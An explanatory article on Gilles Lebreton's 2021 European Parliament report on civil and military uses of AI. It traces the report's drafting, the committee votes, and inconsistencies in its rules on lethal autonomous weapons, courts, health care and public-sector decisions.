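# Gilles Lebreton's European Parliament report on civil and military uses of AI

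## Lebreton and the drafting of the report, up to December 2020

Gilles Lebreton is a French professor of public law who sat in the European Parliament for the Rassemblement National, Marine Le Pen's party. In 2020 he drafted a report for Parliament on artificial intelligence and international law. It covers military uses of AI, especially autonomous weapons, and the use of AI by public bodies such as courts and health services. Parliament adopted it as a non-binding resolution on 20 January 2021. The report carries his name because he was its rapporteur, the member of Parliament (MEP) who drafts a committee's report and guides it to the vote. Much of the wording came from other people, and identifying which parts are his requires checking the drafts.

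Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) are weapons that can select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. Selecting and attacking targets are called a weapon's critical functions. Meaningful human control is the requirement that people understand such a system, decide on its use of force, be able to stop it and answer for what it does. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, obliges fighters to tell civilians from combatants (distinction), to keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain (proportionality) and to take care in planning and carrying out attacks (precaution). "State authority", a phrase from the report's title, means the powers that public bodies exercise, such as judging cases or running public health services.

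### The rapporteur

Lebreton earned a doctorate in public law at Panthéon-Assas University in Paris in 1987. He taught at the University of Le Havre from 1990 and was a dean there for five years. He has written textbooks on administrative law and civil liberties. From 2011 he advised Le Pen on higher education. He was elected to the European Parliament in 2014 and joined its Legal Affairs Committee. He was re-elected in 2019 and left when his second term ended in July 2024.

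Most of his reports there were routine legal work. Parltrack's *9 Reports of Gilles LEBRETON*, a list on a site that republishes Parliament's records, includes five on requests to lift an MEP's immunity, two on the law protecting industrial designs and one on the Philippines joining the Hague Convention on child abduction. In those eight he was responding to a request or proposal put before the committee, but he could draft the AI report from scratch.

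Lebreton was a slightly surprising choice to draft the report. After the 2019 election, he and the Rassemblement National's other MEPs sat in Identity and Democracy (ID), a far-right group of 73 members. That June, Agence Europe's *Distribution of parliamentary committees, a cordon sanitaire could be prepared* reported that ID was in line to chair two committees, Agriculture and Legal Affairs. Socialist, liberal and green groups then agreed to keep anti-EU members from heading any committee, according to Euronews' *Far right blocked from powerful positions in European Parliament* (2019). On 10 July, the Legal Affairs Committee rejected Lebreton, ID's nominee for chair, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs apply cordon sanitaire against Identity and Democracy political group*.

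Six months later the same committee made him rapporteur. The *cordon sanitaire*, the other groups' practice of keeping the far right out of posts, evidently applied to the chair but not to reports, at least in Legal Affairs. The Foreign Affairs Committee was stricter. In 2020 its group coordinators gave ID a report on the Arab Peninsula, but the Socialists and Democrats (S&D) demanded a vote of the full committee, which ID lost by 33 to 26 with 12 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament's Committee on Foreign Affairs blocks allocation of an own-initiative report*.

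### An own-initiative report, and why this one began

With few exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose EU laws. A parliamentary committee can, however, draw up an own-initiative report without a legislative proposal and send it to the full Parliament. If the plenary adopts the report, the resulting resolution can make demands of the Commission and national governments, and it can establish a position that MEPs will have to consider when a law is proposed. The resolution does not change any law, and nobody has to act on it. Lebreton's text ends with an instruction to Parliament's President to forward it to the Council, which represents the national governments, and the Commission.

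Lebreton's report was an ordinary own-initiative report under Rule 54 of Parliament's rules of procedure. A legislative own-initiative report is a stronger instrument, which formally asks the Commission to propose a law. The Legal Affairs Committee produced three other AI reports in 2020, on ethics, civil liability and intellectual property. Agence Europe's *European Parliament Committee on Legal Affairs adopts draft reports on artificial intelligence* noted that two of them were legislative.

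Parliament had already called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in a 2014 resolution on armed drones. In a resolution of 12 September 2018, it called for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) that strike without meaningful human control, and for negotiations on a binding treaty. *European Parliament's New Guidelines on Military and Non-Military use of AI*, an article on the committee's text, mentions the 2018 resolution alongside the work of the UN's Group of Governmental Experts, the forum where states discuss these weapons. Lebreton cites the 2018 resolution as his reason for giving LAWS separate principles.

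The finished report also contains a recital noting that the Commission's White Paper on AI leaves out military uses. That omission cannot have prompted the report, because Parliament announced the referral to Legal Affairs on 16 January 2020, according to the procedure file, the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence*, and the Commission published the White Paper on 19 February. The point was not in Lebreton's draft and was added as amendment 23 in September, as the list on Parltrack shows. The White Paper strengthened the case for the report once work was under way. The report more likely arose because the EU was turning to AI regulation across policy areas that year and Parliament was dividing up the subject. The title supports this explanation, since it includes the words "outside the scope of criminal justice" because a separate report dealt with AI in criminal law.

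Lebreton also worked on that file, and his amendments to it are a useful example of his own drafting. He proposed changing the draft's statement that AI technologies "will" help to reduce crime to "may". The draft also said that the right to a fair trial applies to law enforcement, and he wanted that right upheld "in all circumstances", particularly where AI is used. Parltrack's *Activities of Gilles LEBRETON related to 2020/2016(INI)* lists ten such amendments, dated June 2020.

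### From the working document to 135 amendments

The committee appointed Lebreton on 27 January 2020. The other groups named shadow rapporteurs, MEPs who follow a report and negotiate its text for their group. They were Emil Radev for the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), Marcos Ros Sempere for S&D, Karen Melchior for the liberal Renew group, Sergey Lagodinsky for the Greens, Angel Dzhambazki for the national-conservative ECR and Emmanuel Maurel for the Left.

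Lebreton published a working document on 29 April, mostly about LAWS and the UN talks. Agence Europe's *Idea of a European Artificial Intelligence Agency is controversial in European Parliament* reported that the committee postponed its discussion of the document.

The committee debated the file on 16 June. Several members said that the report should also cover state authority outside the military field, and some asked for private international law, the rules that decide which country's courts and laws govern a cross-border dispute. State authority had been in the title from the start, but the working document had given no concrete example of AI challenging it. For state authority, Lebreton picked two areas he considered especially sensitive, health and justice. He also added a short passage on private international law.

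His draft followed on 14 July, with 27 substantive paragraphs. According to *European Parliament's New Guidelines on Military and Non-Military use of AI*, it treated LAWS as lawful only if a human could take over command at any time, and called for a ban on systems without any human control. By 15 September the committee had received 135 amendments. Ros Sempere signed 57 of them, listed in Parltrack's *57 Amendments of Marcos ROS SEMPERE related to 2020/2013(INI)*, and many survived. He proposed replacing Lebreton's definition of artificial intelligence with definitions of "AI-system" and "autonomous", which the adopted report uses almost word for word. The report's paragraphs on irregular warfare, certification and audit, and the responsibility of states and individuals for what military AI does also follow his amendments closely. He also proposed deleting Lebreton's paragraphs on patients'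 data, the doctor-patient relationship and judges' use of AI, but all three stayed in.

Lebreton's draft closes with the principle that AI is a scientific advance that must not undermine the law, and that the "power of algorithms" must never lead to the flouting of democracy and the rule of law. The adopted text keeps the first part. In the second, it replaces the "power of algorithms" with "AI, robotics and related technologies", much as Ros Sempere had proposed, and adds fundamental rights to the list of things to protect.

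Four other committees sent opinions, which are suggestions for the responsible committee's report. Foreign Affairs was an associated committee, which gave it a larger say on matters within its field. Constitutional Affairs declined to give an opinion.

| Committee | Drafted by | Vote in 2020 | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign Affairs | Urmas Paet (Renew) | 6 July | 60 | 6 | 4 |
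| Internal Market | Andreas Schwab (EPP) | 7 July | 39 | 1 | 4 |
| Transport | Ondřej Kovařík (Renew) | 14 July | 36 | 8 | 5 |
| Civil Liberties | Patryk Jaki (ECR) | 17 November | 56 | 4 | 0 |

The roll calls in the committee's report, the European Parliament's *Rapport sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2021), show that all thirteen abstentions in July came from Lebreton's own group, ID, as did the single vote against in Internal Market. The abstainers included members of his own party's delegation. Most of the remaining opposition came from the Left, joined in Transport by five Greens. By November ID had moved to support, and its six members on Civil Liberties all voted for that committee's opinion.

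The other committees' opinions changed the report's structure and content. Lebreton's draft had no section on transport, but the adopted text has an eleven-paragraph section, most of which repeats or condenses the Transport Committee's suggestions. Passages on deepfakes and social scoring come almost verbatim from the Civil Liberties Committee's opinion, and the call for an arms-control regime for AI weapons comes from the Foreign Affairs Committee's. The draft had 27 paragraphs, and the adopted text has 95, plus the formal one that forwards the text.

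### Lebreton's own reasoning

As rapporteur, Lebreton remained solely responsible for the report's explanatory statement, which the committee did not vote on.

The statement opens with AI as a challenge to international law and, more broadly, to the authority of states. Lebreton argues that the EU's professed values entitle it to address legal limits on military AI, provided that it respects the powers of the member states and of the UN. He then explains the order of the military part, which begins with principles for every military use, from logistics and data processing to decision support and weapons. LAWS get additional principles because they are especially dangerous. The European Defence Fund comes last. It supports his argument because it already pays for military research that uses AI, which involves the EU whether or not it has a policy.

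The statement gives less reasoning for the civil part of the report. Lebreton included health and justice because members asked him to cover state authority and he judged those two areas the most sensitive. He covered private international law briefly because Parliament limits the length of such reports. The statement does not mention transport, deepfakes or social scoring, so it describes the report he drafted in July better than the one the committee adopted in December.

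Lebreton writes that the parts share an awareness that AI can endanger democratic principles and the rule of law, and that these dangers call for lucidity. He ends by quoting the German philosopher Martin Heidegger's warning, from the lecture *The Question Concerning Technology*, that we are delivered over to technology in the worst way when we consider it something neutral. Lebreton uses the line more narrowly than Heidegger did. Heidegger was attacking the idea that technology is a tool which people need only master. He thought modern technology was a way of seeing the world that turns everything into a stock of resources, and that the wish to control it belonged to the same outlook. Lebreton, by contrast, proposes control as the remedy, through law and through a human with the power to switch the system off. A jurist can borrow the warning without Heidegger's metaphysics, and it is then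 a reasonable argument for regulating AI early, though not for the particular rules Lebreton proposed.

### The committee vote of 10 December 2020

The Legal Affairs Committee adopted the report by 16 votes to 4, with no abstentions. The European Parliament's press release, *Artificial Intelligence*, gave these figures and led with the condition that lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) be lawful only under human control.

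Those in favour were seven EPP members, all three from ID (Lebreton, Gunnar Beck and Jean-Paul Garraud), two from ECR, two from Renew, the non-attached Italian Sabrina Pignedoli and one Green, Heidi Hautala. The four against were Lagodinsky and Maurel, the Green and Left shadow rapporteurs, and two Renew members, Pascal Durand and Stéphane Séjourné. Hautala thus voted differently from Lagodinsky, and Durand and Séjourné from Renew's shadow rapporteur, Melchior, who supported the text. Maurel, Durand and Séjourné were French. Durand and Séjourné had won their seats on Emmanuel Macron's list, the Rassemblement National's main rival in the 2019 election. Domestic politics may explain their votes, but the published record gives no reason for them. In earlier Foreign Affairs amendments, listed in Parltrack's *Activities of Emmanuel MAUREL related to 2020/2013(INI)*, Maurel named Russia and the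 United States as the main developers of LAWS and asked them to stop. The amendments give some idea of his concerns but do not explain his December vote.

The largest gap in the roll call is in S&D. The European Parliament's report lists five of the group's members as present but in no voting column: Ibán García del Blanco, Franco Roberti, Marcos Ros Sempere, Tiemo Wölken and Bettina Vollath. Neither the report nor the press release explains why. They may have been reluctant to back a report by an ID rapporteur, which would match what S&D did in Foreign Affairs that year, but this is a guess. They may instead have objected to the text, since Ros Sempere had lost on several points. That explanation fits somewhat less well, because he had also written a fair share of the text, and three weeks earlier Vollath had voted for the Civil Liberties opinion, large parts of which went into the report.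 Had all five voted against the report, it would still have passed by 16 to 9.

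## What the report says about military AI and autonomous weapons

The text that the Legal Affairs Committee passed in December 2020 deals with military AI in paragraphs 3 to 50, about half of it. Some apply to every military use of AI, from supply software to missiles. Others concern only LAWS and are hard to reconcile, because their drafters did not all mean the same thing by the term.

### Rules for every military use

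Paragraph 3 requires meaningful human control over AI in both military and civil settings. A person must always have the means to correct, halt or disable the system if it behaves unexpectedly, comes under cyberattack or falls into the wrong hands. Lebreton's draft, much of which survives as struck-out wording in the amendments on Parltrack, covered only military uses and omitted the word "meaningful".

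Being able to halt a weapon gives an operator much less control than deciding what it attacks. Paragraph 26, which comes from the Foreign Affairs Committee's opinion, requires more than the ability to halt a weapon. The operator must fully understand the situation, notice when it changes and be able to intervene in an attack or end it, and the system must be predictable and reliable. Paragraphs 35 and 49 extend meaningful control to the critical functions, including during deployment. Together these passages give a fair idea of what the committee meant by meaningful human control, but the report doesn't define the term or specify how much time or information an operator needs.

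Under paragraph 8, humans remain responsible for autonomous decisions, and it must be possible to identify the person responsible for each one. Paragraph 9 makes states, parties to a conflict and individuals responsible for unforeseen or unwanted effects as well as anticipated ones. It gives no way of dividing the blame among them.

The report also says, in paragraph 12, that a state cannot claim an exemption from humanitarian law because a weapon is new. This comes from the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, which treated humanitarian law as covering future weapons as well as past ones. The paragraph was not in Lebreton's draft. It began as amendment 51 in the list on Parltrack, where the English version uses the odd phrase "principle of originality".

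Paragraph 25 lists fifteen principles for AI systems, including proportionality, which it says a human being must always assess. Lebreton's draft would also have accepted an assessment that a person had "expressly approved", so software could have made the assessment and an officer approved it. The committee removed that option. It kept his description of proportionality as a balance between the objective pursued and the means used, which is looser than the rule in humanitarian law because it leaves out harm to civilians. His description is closer to the test that courts apply to government measures in administrative law, his academic field.

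### The paragraphs on weapons

Paragraph 27 defines lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) as weapon systems "without meaningful human control over the critical functions" of selecting and attacking individual targets. Parliament had used this definition in its 2018 resolution. It is narrower than the common one, which depends only on whether a human decides on each attack. The paragraph repeats Parliament's demand for a common position (a policy agreed by all EU governments) to prevent the development, production and use of LAWS, and its call for negotiations on a ban. Under a further rule, human operators must always make the decision to select a target and use lethal force with any weapon that has some autonomy, not just LAWS.

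Paragraph 29, a single sentence, calls for an EU-wide strategy against lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) and a ban on "killer robots". It does not define killer robots. If the term means the same thing as LAWS, the paragraph calls for a ban on all LAWS.

The minimum requirements in paragraph 30 apply to all military AI. A system must be able to tell combatants from non-combatants and recognise when a fighter is surrendering or is out of action through injury or capture. It must not have indiscriminate effects, cause unnecessary suffering, be biased or learn from deliberately incomplete data. Most of this makes sense only for weapons, since a program that schedules fuel deliveries, for example, does not need to recognise a surrender. The wording shows signs of haste. Ros Sempere, the Socialist shadow rapporteur, proposed the paragraph in amendment 64, which had a word missing and would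 have required that military AI not be "trained on data". The committee corrected that phrase, but the adopted paragraph still has another error, requiring systems to distinguish between "combatants, non-combatants and combatants".

Under paragraph 34, LAWS may be used only as a last resort, and they are lawful only under human control strict enough for a person to take over command at any time. Systems entirely outside human control and oversight must be banned without exception. The report gives no test for when use counts as a last resort. The phrase could mean that no other weapon would work, or that the user's own forces would otherwise be lost, and these two readings would permit quite different uses.

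Under paragraph 37, states may use LAWS only in clearly defined cases and under authorisation procedures set out in advance in detailed documents. The state concerned, whether or not it belongs to NATO, must give the public, or at least its national parliament, access to those documents.

Paragraph 38 of the report requires LAWS to comply with the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, including its prohibition of "excessively injurious" weapons. This adds little by itself, because the convention works through separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, and has none on LAWS. Paragraph 39 suggests adding LAWS to the weapons covered by the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty to prevent their uncontrolled spread. The treaty already covers tanks, combat aircraft and missiles, whether or not a person controls them, so the change would matter mainly for autonomous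 systems that fit none of its categories.

Under paragraph 40, LAWS must not look human, so that nobody confuses a person with a robot. This paragraph and the one on the Arms Trade Treaty almost certainly come from Lebreton's draft, since they appear where its paragraphs 12 and 13 would fall and nobody tabled an amendment to either.

Paragraph 41 welcomes an agreement between Parliament and the Council to exclude certain lethal autonomous weapons from the European Defence Fund, namely those "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over decisions to select and engage targets. Lebreton's draft instead had two paragraphs on the fund. One recalled that it exists to finance innovative military research, especially on AI, even when the research concerns lethal autonomous weapons. The other suggested reminding companies that the money did not relieve them of their legal duties. Ros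 Sempere proposed deleting both paragraphs, and neither is in the final report. The exclusion is less complete than it looks, since a weapon with a working override arguably has the *possibility* of meaningful control even if the operator rarely uses the override.

### Three weapons

Three imaginary drones illustrate the inconsistency. Software flies the piloted drone and tracks targets, but an operator picks every target and orders every strike. The supervised drone finds and attacks vehicles by itself while an operator watches and can call it off. The unlinked drone also finds and attacks vehicles by itself, but it has no radio connection, so nobody can stop it after launch. Military writers call these arrangements human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop, respectively.

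| Paragraph | Piloted drone | Supervised drone | Unlinked drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: a person can correct, halt or disable it | Complies | Complies if the operator has time to react | Fails |
| 25: a person judges proportionality | Complies | Complies only if the operator judges each attack in time | Fails, unless a judgement before launch is enough |
| 27: definition of LAWS | Not LAWS | Depends on whether a power to stop is meaningful control | LAWS |
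| 27: a person decides on target and attack | Complies | Fails | Fails |
| 29: ban on "killer robots" | Not affected | Unclear | Banned |
| 34: last resort and strict control | Not affected | Lawful as a last resort | Banned without exception |
| 37 to 40: authorisation, treaties, appearance | Not affected | Apply if it is LAWS | No practical effect, as it is banned |
| 41: Defence Fund | Eligible | Probably eligible | Excluded |

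The rules on responsibility and new weapons in paragraphs 8, 9 and 12 apply to all three drones. So do the minimum requirements in paragraph 30, but these are hardest for the unlinked drone to meet, because it would have to recognise a surrendering soldier with nobody to correct it.

The report clearly permits the piloted drone and would clearly ban the unlinked drone, but its position on the supervised drone is unclear. If the operator's power to call the drone off counts as meaningful human control, the drone is not LAWS under paragraph 27, and the last-resort clause in paragraph 34 does not apply to it. That clause applies to nothing that anyone could lawfully use, because it permits LAWS only under strict human control, and the definition of LAWS excludes weapons under such control. If the power to call the drone off is not enough, the drone is LAWS. Paragraph 27 then calls on EU governments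 to prevent its development, production and use, while paragraph 34 makes it lawful as a last resort. Either way, the drone violates the rule that a human must select the target.

Nothing in paragraph 34 makes its permission for LAWS temporary. The paragraph could still be read as a stopgap that governs these weapons until a treaty bans them, which would fit with paragraph 32, where the report expresses regret that no global convention on their use exists. But detailed authorisation procedures and export controls would be strange for weapons that were about to become illegal.

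The defence publisher Janes gave two different but accurate accounts of the text. In December 2020 it quoted the committee's statement that lethal autonomous weapon systems should be a last resort and lawful only under human control. The following month, its *New European Parliament report calls for hemming in use of military AI* described a demand for an EU strategy to prohibit them. Finabel (2026), a research centre for European land forces, found that neither the EU nor the wider world has binding legislation on AI in armed conflict, so governments have not had to choose between the two readings.

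### How the inconsistency arose

Lebreton's draft defined lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in a way that was consistent with the rules it proposed for them. It described LAWS as weapons capable of identifying a target and deciding to attack it "without human intervention". A supervised drone fits this definition because it can act without intervention, even though a person may intervene. The draft's condition that a human could take over command could therefore apply to some LAWS, as could the authorisation procedures and treaty obligations that followed it.

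Ros Sempere's amendment 61 replaced the definition with Parliament's older and narrower one. His amendment 63 added the ban on killer robots. He also proposed deleting the paragraphs on authorisation and on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which would have removed some of the rules that treat LAWS as usable. The committee accepted his definition and the ban but kept those paragraphs.

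The committee was not solely responsible for the inconsistency, because Lebreton's own amendments also conflicted. He defined lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) as weapons without meaningful human control, but proposed in amendment 68 that they "can be authorized only if" they are under strict human control. The adopted paragraph 34 keeps Lebreton's "lawful", adds the last-resort condition, and justifies it with Ros Sempere's argument that human intervention and supervision are essential in lethal decisions.

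The committee opinions made matters worse. Paragraph 32, which comes from the Civil Liberties Committee, recalls Parliament's support for banning the development, production and use of LAWS, with no exception for weapons under control. The rule in paragraph 27 about human operators comes from the Foreign Affairs Committee, whose opinion required a human decision on lethal action by weapons with a high level of autonomy. The Legal Affairs Committee widened the rule by changing "high" to "a certain" level and adding the selection of the target. These small changes rule out the supervised drone, and it's not clear that anyone checked them against paragraph 34.

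### The Foreign Affairs opinion

The opinion that Urmas Paet drafted for the Foreign Affairs Committee, printed in the European Parliament's report, was stricter on weapons than the report in some respects. It made compliance with humanitarian law the minimum standard for using AI in war. It also invoked the Martens clause, a provision from 1899 that protects people under the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no treaty covers their case. Its list of minimum requirements was longer too. Systems had to distinguish military from civilian targets, "individualise" the use of force and not target a category of people. The last requirement would have ruled out, for example, a weapon set to attack any man of fighting age in an area. Legal Affairs used Ros Sempere's shorter list, which has none of these three requirements.

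The most striking difference is that the report omits the request, in paragraph 3 of the opinion, that developers of LAWS stop all design, prototyping and production. The request seems to have started with Maurel's amendment on Russia and the United States. Foreign Affairs removed the two names and addressed the request to every developer, which would have included European companies. Ros Sempere's amendments brought other parts of the same paragraph into Legal Affairs, including the appeal to AI researchers that became paragraph 7 of the report, but not this request. No explanation has been published. The most likely reason is that a call to stop making LAWS would contradict rules for authorising their use, although the committee accepted other contradictions of that kind.

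The copying also changed the meaning of a sentence. Under the opinion, no authority may certify an AI system that violates humanitarian principles. Paragraph 7 of the report omits that condition, so read literally it forbids certifying any military AI system, even though paragraph 14 asks for rigorous certification.

The opinion encouraged states to assess what their national security could gain from AI weapons, so it did not argue consistently for a ban either. This passage became paragraph 36, which also warns that such weapons could malfunction because of bad code or a cyberattack. Parltrack's *Activities of Markéta GREGOROVÁ related to 2020/2013(INI)* shows that Gregorová, a Czech MEP, added this warning. In the full list of amendments, hers also called for governments to threaten attackers with a response severe enough to deter them, which assumes that Europe would have the weapons.

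### Regulated use or a full ban

Lebreton thought the law should govern these weapons and ban only those beyond human control. Janes reported that after the plenary vote he said AI must always remain a tool for assisting decisions. Taken strictly, that would permit a piloted drone but not a supervised one, so it was more restrictive than the clause in his report. *European Parliament’s Report on Artificial Intelligence* quotes a statement in which he described the report as recommendations for using AI in "three areas of state sovereignty", including the military. If military AI is a matter of state sovereignty, it makes sense to let the state decide whether to use a weapon and have it publish its rules.

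Other MEPs argued for regulated use on military or humanitarian grounds. Paet's draft opinion suggested that AI weapons could reduce human error and so improve compliance with humanitarian law. The final version replaced this with the milder claim that they could support human decisions. Paet's draft had also made the Martens clause the "ultimate test" of whether a system was admissible. Nathalie Loiseau, a French member of Renew, wanted the clause to "guide" that judgment instead, according to Parltrack's *5 Amendments of Nathalie LOISEAU related to 2020/2013(INI)*. The wording matters because opponents of LAWS can appeal to public conscience against a whole class of weapons, however accurate they are.

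Two proposals made in the Legal Affairs Committee did not reach the report: that European rules should not reduce the effectiveness of national or NATO armies (amendment 80), and that the Defence Fund should give priority to robots that keep soldiers out of danger (amendment 83). The strongest of these arguments is the one about human error, since it would favour LAWS even for someone who cared only about civilians. But it depends on machines making fewer mistakes in actual combat, and its supporters offered no evidence that they do.

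Damien Cottier, a Swiss liberal, later defended a similar division in a report for the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. According to the assembly, his committee supported a "two-tier approach". It considered LAWS that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command to be illegal already, and called for clear regulation of LAWS in general. Lebreton's July draft had much the same structure. Both needed a broad definition like his, because rules for LAWS can cover weapons under human control only if the term includes them.

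The case for a full ban came mostly from the Left. According to Parltrack's *6 Amendments of Mick WALLACE related to 2020/2013(INI)*, the Irish MEP asked Foreign Affairs to support a ban on all autonomous weapons "regardless of the degree of automation", and an end to research into automating weapons by stages. He also wanted to delete the minimum requirements and the assessment of security benefits. This is consistent with a full ban, since conditions for using a weapon imply that using it can be acceptable. Parltrack's *Activities of Özlem DEMIREL related to 2020/2013(INI)* lists the same six amendments under the German MEP who followed the opinion for the Left. Wallace was one of the six members who voted against the opinion.

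Amendments in the Civil Liberties Committee, also listed on Parltrack, gave reasons for a ban. Amendment 42 argued that AI weapons are so complex, and their behaviour so hard to predict, that nobody can properly define or monitor "meaningful human oversight", least of all in war. It warned that negotiators would spend years on definitions while armies deployed the weapons. It concluded that the precautionary principle, which favours acting against a serious risk before the evidence is complete, required an immediate ban on all autonomous weapons, not just fully autonomous ones. Amendment 28 cited the conventions on chemical and biological weapons as proof that states can outlaw an entire category of weapons.

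The supporters of regulation never really answered the argument about definitions, and the report offers some evidence for that argument. A committee of lawyers and legislators, under no military pressure, could not keep to one meaning of LAWS between paragraphs 27 and 34. But a ban "regardless of the degree of automation" needs a definition too. Homing missiles and automatic ship defences have been in service for decades, and piloted drones use software to follow their targets. Neither Wallace's amendments nor those in the Civil Liberties committee set a minimum level of autonomy for a weapon to count as autonomous.

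## What the report says about AI in courts, health care and surveillance

Lebreton's July draft had eight paragraphs on state authority outside the military, covering private companies, public services, hospitals and courts. The adopted text has 26, numbered 51 to 76. Other members and committees supplied most of the additions, including everything on facial recognition, social scoring and deepfakes.

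Lebreton wanted AI to stay an aid to human decisions in both civil life and war. Biometric Update's *New European Parliament guidelines for AI and facial recognition invite moratorium consideration* quotes him applying this principle to justice and health, and his paragraphs on judges and doctors follow it closely. The paragraphs on surveillance reflect a different worry, about what governments might do with AI even when a person is fully in charge of it.

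### State power and private companies

Paragraph 51 is the closest to the politics of Lebreton, whose party campaigns on national sovereignty, though only part of it is his. It calls on member states to depend less on foreign data. They must also ensure that powerful private groups do not challenge public authority, let alone replace it, by owning the most advanced AI, especially if a country outside the EU owns the group.

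Lebreton's draft wording, which appears in Parltrack's *15 Amendments of Adrián VÁZQUEZ LÁZARA related to 2020/2013(INI)*, referred to "powerful private groups" but not to foreign data or foreign owners. Amendment 90 added foreign ownership and a condition that states should not significantly distort the market. (The English version of that amendment on Parltrack lacks a "not", so its literal meaning is that states should ensure that private groups do challenge their authority.) The point about foreign data comes from the Transport Committee, which wanted the EU as a whole to reduce its dependence, whereas the Legal Affairs Committee gave that task to the member states.

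In what remains of his own text, Lebreton worries, as a public lawyer, about who exercises public power, and his concern would apply to a French company as much as to an American one. David Cormand, a French Green from the other end of the chamber, had a similar worry. In the Internal Market Committee, he objected to the "decisional hegemony" of certain private actors over AI, according to Parltrack's *Activities of David CORMAND related to 2020/2013(INI)*. That committee did not use the phrase, but it appears in the Civil Liberties opinion and then in paragraph 72 of the report. Cormand wanted to make these companies more accountable under international law and to keep the state's own use of AI under parliamentary scrutiny.

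Paragraph 51 gives states no method for keeping control. One amendment in the Internal Market Committee proposed using open-source technology to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign vendors. The committee kept the goal of reducing dependence but left out open source.

### Courts

Lebreton was fairly enthusiastic about AI in court. According to his draft, judges were increasingly using it to reach faster, more rational decisions that were more in keeping with the law. Paragraph 67 keeps this description and welcomes the prospect of quicker proceedings. Neither version offers evidence that AI makes judgments more rational or more lawful. Paragraph 69, which comes from the Civil Liberties opinion, is more cautious and treats better data analysis and victim protection as possibilities that deserve research, with impact assessments and safeguards against bias.

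Under paragraphs 69 and 92 of the report, only a human may give judgment or take a final decision in court. The judge always keeps final responsibility. Paragraph 92 adds "strict" human verification and due process, wording that follows an amendment by Adrián Vázquez Lázara, a Spanish member of Renew. It also says courts should give reasons for their decisions when they use evidence produced with AI. Under paragraph 73, the public must know about the use of AI in justice, biased programming must not increase discrimination, and people keep their right of appeal under national law.

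Lebreton's draft of paragraph 73 said that everyone has a right of access to a judge, and that every judge may depart from the solution the AI suggests. Curiously, the committee changed both rights to refer to a "public official" in the adopted text. This helps someone dealing with a benefits office, for instance, but it also means that a sentence about justice no longer guarantees access to a judge. Judges presumably count as officials here, and paragraph 89 expressly lets them reject an AI's suggestion in cross-border cases.

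A right to depart from the AI's advice does little good if judges hardly ever use it. The Civil Liberties Committee saw this problem, and its warning about people who decide solely on the basis of machine-generated data, profiles and recommendations became paragraph 22, among the military provisions. The remedies in that paragraph are independent audits and stress tests, which might catch a bad system but would not make a busy judge reconsider a particular case. If AI saves time in court, it will probably do so partly because judges check less themselves. The committee could have required judges to record why they followed the AI's advice, or to form a view before seeing it, but it proposed no such safeguard.

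In *Pirates*, a statement issued on the day of the plenary vote, German Pirate Party MEP Patrick Breyer called the report flawed because it recommends error-prone technology in judicial procedures and public spaces. His criticism is partly fair on courts, since paragraph 67 welcomes the technology without addressing how often it is wrong. But in November Breyer had voted for the Civil Liberties opinion, which also described AI as promising for the justice system.

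According to paragraphs 88 to 90, AI could help to settle questions of private international law, but its programming must not systematically favour one nation's law over another's. The report also asks for special European rules on cross-border damage caused by self-driving vehicles. Both points were in Lebreton's draft. Amendment 128 would have let each member state decide whether to apply the vehicle rules, but the committee did not accept it. Paragraph 92 adds that the ordinary rules on jurisdiction should continue to apply, partly to limit forum shopping, where a party picks the country whose courts suit it best. Cormand had proposed almost the same sentence in the Internal Market Committee.

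### Health care

Lebreton added health after the June 2020 debate. *European Parliament's Report on Artificial Intelligence* quotes a statement in which he names it as one of three areas of state sovereignty. This makes sense in the context of EU law, which leaves the organisation of health care to national governments.

Paragraph 63 lists health care uses of AI, including diagnostic software, robot-assisted surgery, companion robots for elderly people and programs that forecast epidemics. Under the next two paragraphs, all uses of AI in public health must protect patients' personal data and prevent it from spreading uncontrolled, respect equal access to care, preserve the relationship between patient and doctor, and be consistent with the Hippocratic oath. The doctor must always have the possibility and the responsibility ("la possibilité et la responsabilité" in the French text) of departing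 from the AI's answer.

The report gives doctors a responsibility to depart from the AI's answer, which is closer to a duty to overrule it when it is wrong. Amendment 111 had the doctor "maintaining responsibility for any decision", which means only that the doctor answers for the outcome. Under the report's wording, a doctor who follows a mistaken recommendation could be at fault for not noticing the mistake, even if the software is usually more accurate than doctors are. These paragraphs do not address cases where a doctor overrules a correct answer and the patient suffers. They also do not divide the blame between the doctor, the hospital and the manufacturer, although the committee had a separate report on civil liability that year.

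The committees wrote their texts during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic but said surprisingly little about it. The draft opinion for the Internal Market Committee had a paragraph on contact-tracing apps. Members proposed that the apps be voluntary, that developers publish the source code, and that the apps stop working when the pandemic ended. The committee left the subject out of its final opinion. The Civil Liberties Committee also dropped a paragraph on using AI against the virus.

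### Decisions by public bodies

Paragraph 58 could affect more people than the provisions on courts, because it covers any decision that a public authority bases on information from an AI system, which could include a tax assessment or the allocation of a school place. The authority should tell the person that it used AI and let them contest the decision. They can also choose to have the challenge settled without AI. Lebreton's draft applied only to decisions based "solely or largely" on an AI's output. The committee removed that threshold, so the paragraph seems to apply even when AI made only a minor contribution.

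The same paragraph contains the most serious editing error in the civil part. It keeps the draft's wording, which gives people a right to receive promptly "the information referred to in the preceding paragraph". In the draft, that paragraph was about AI systems that deal with the public in public services. The committee dropped it but kept the reference, which now points to paragraph 57, on cybersecurity. The report therefore no longer specifies what information people have a right to. Presumably it meant some explanation of how the system worked, but a legislator who wanted to turn the demand into law would have to define the right from scratch.

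The report also calls for explainable algorithms, regulatory oversight and an impact assessment before a public body starts using AI (paragraph 62). Paragraph 61 restates existing EU data protection law, which prohibits decisions that are based solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person, unless EU or national law authorises them with safeguards. The paragraph is more modest than an amendment in the Civil Liberties Committee, which had called for a ban on automated legal or administrative decisions that people cannot contest. Paragraph 61 also does not cover an official who approves every recommendation without reading it, because the decision is then formally no longer solely automated.

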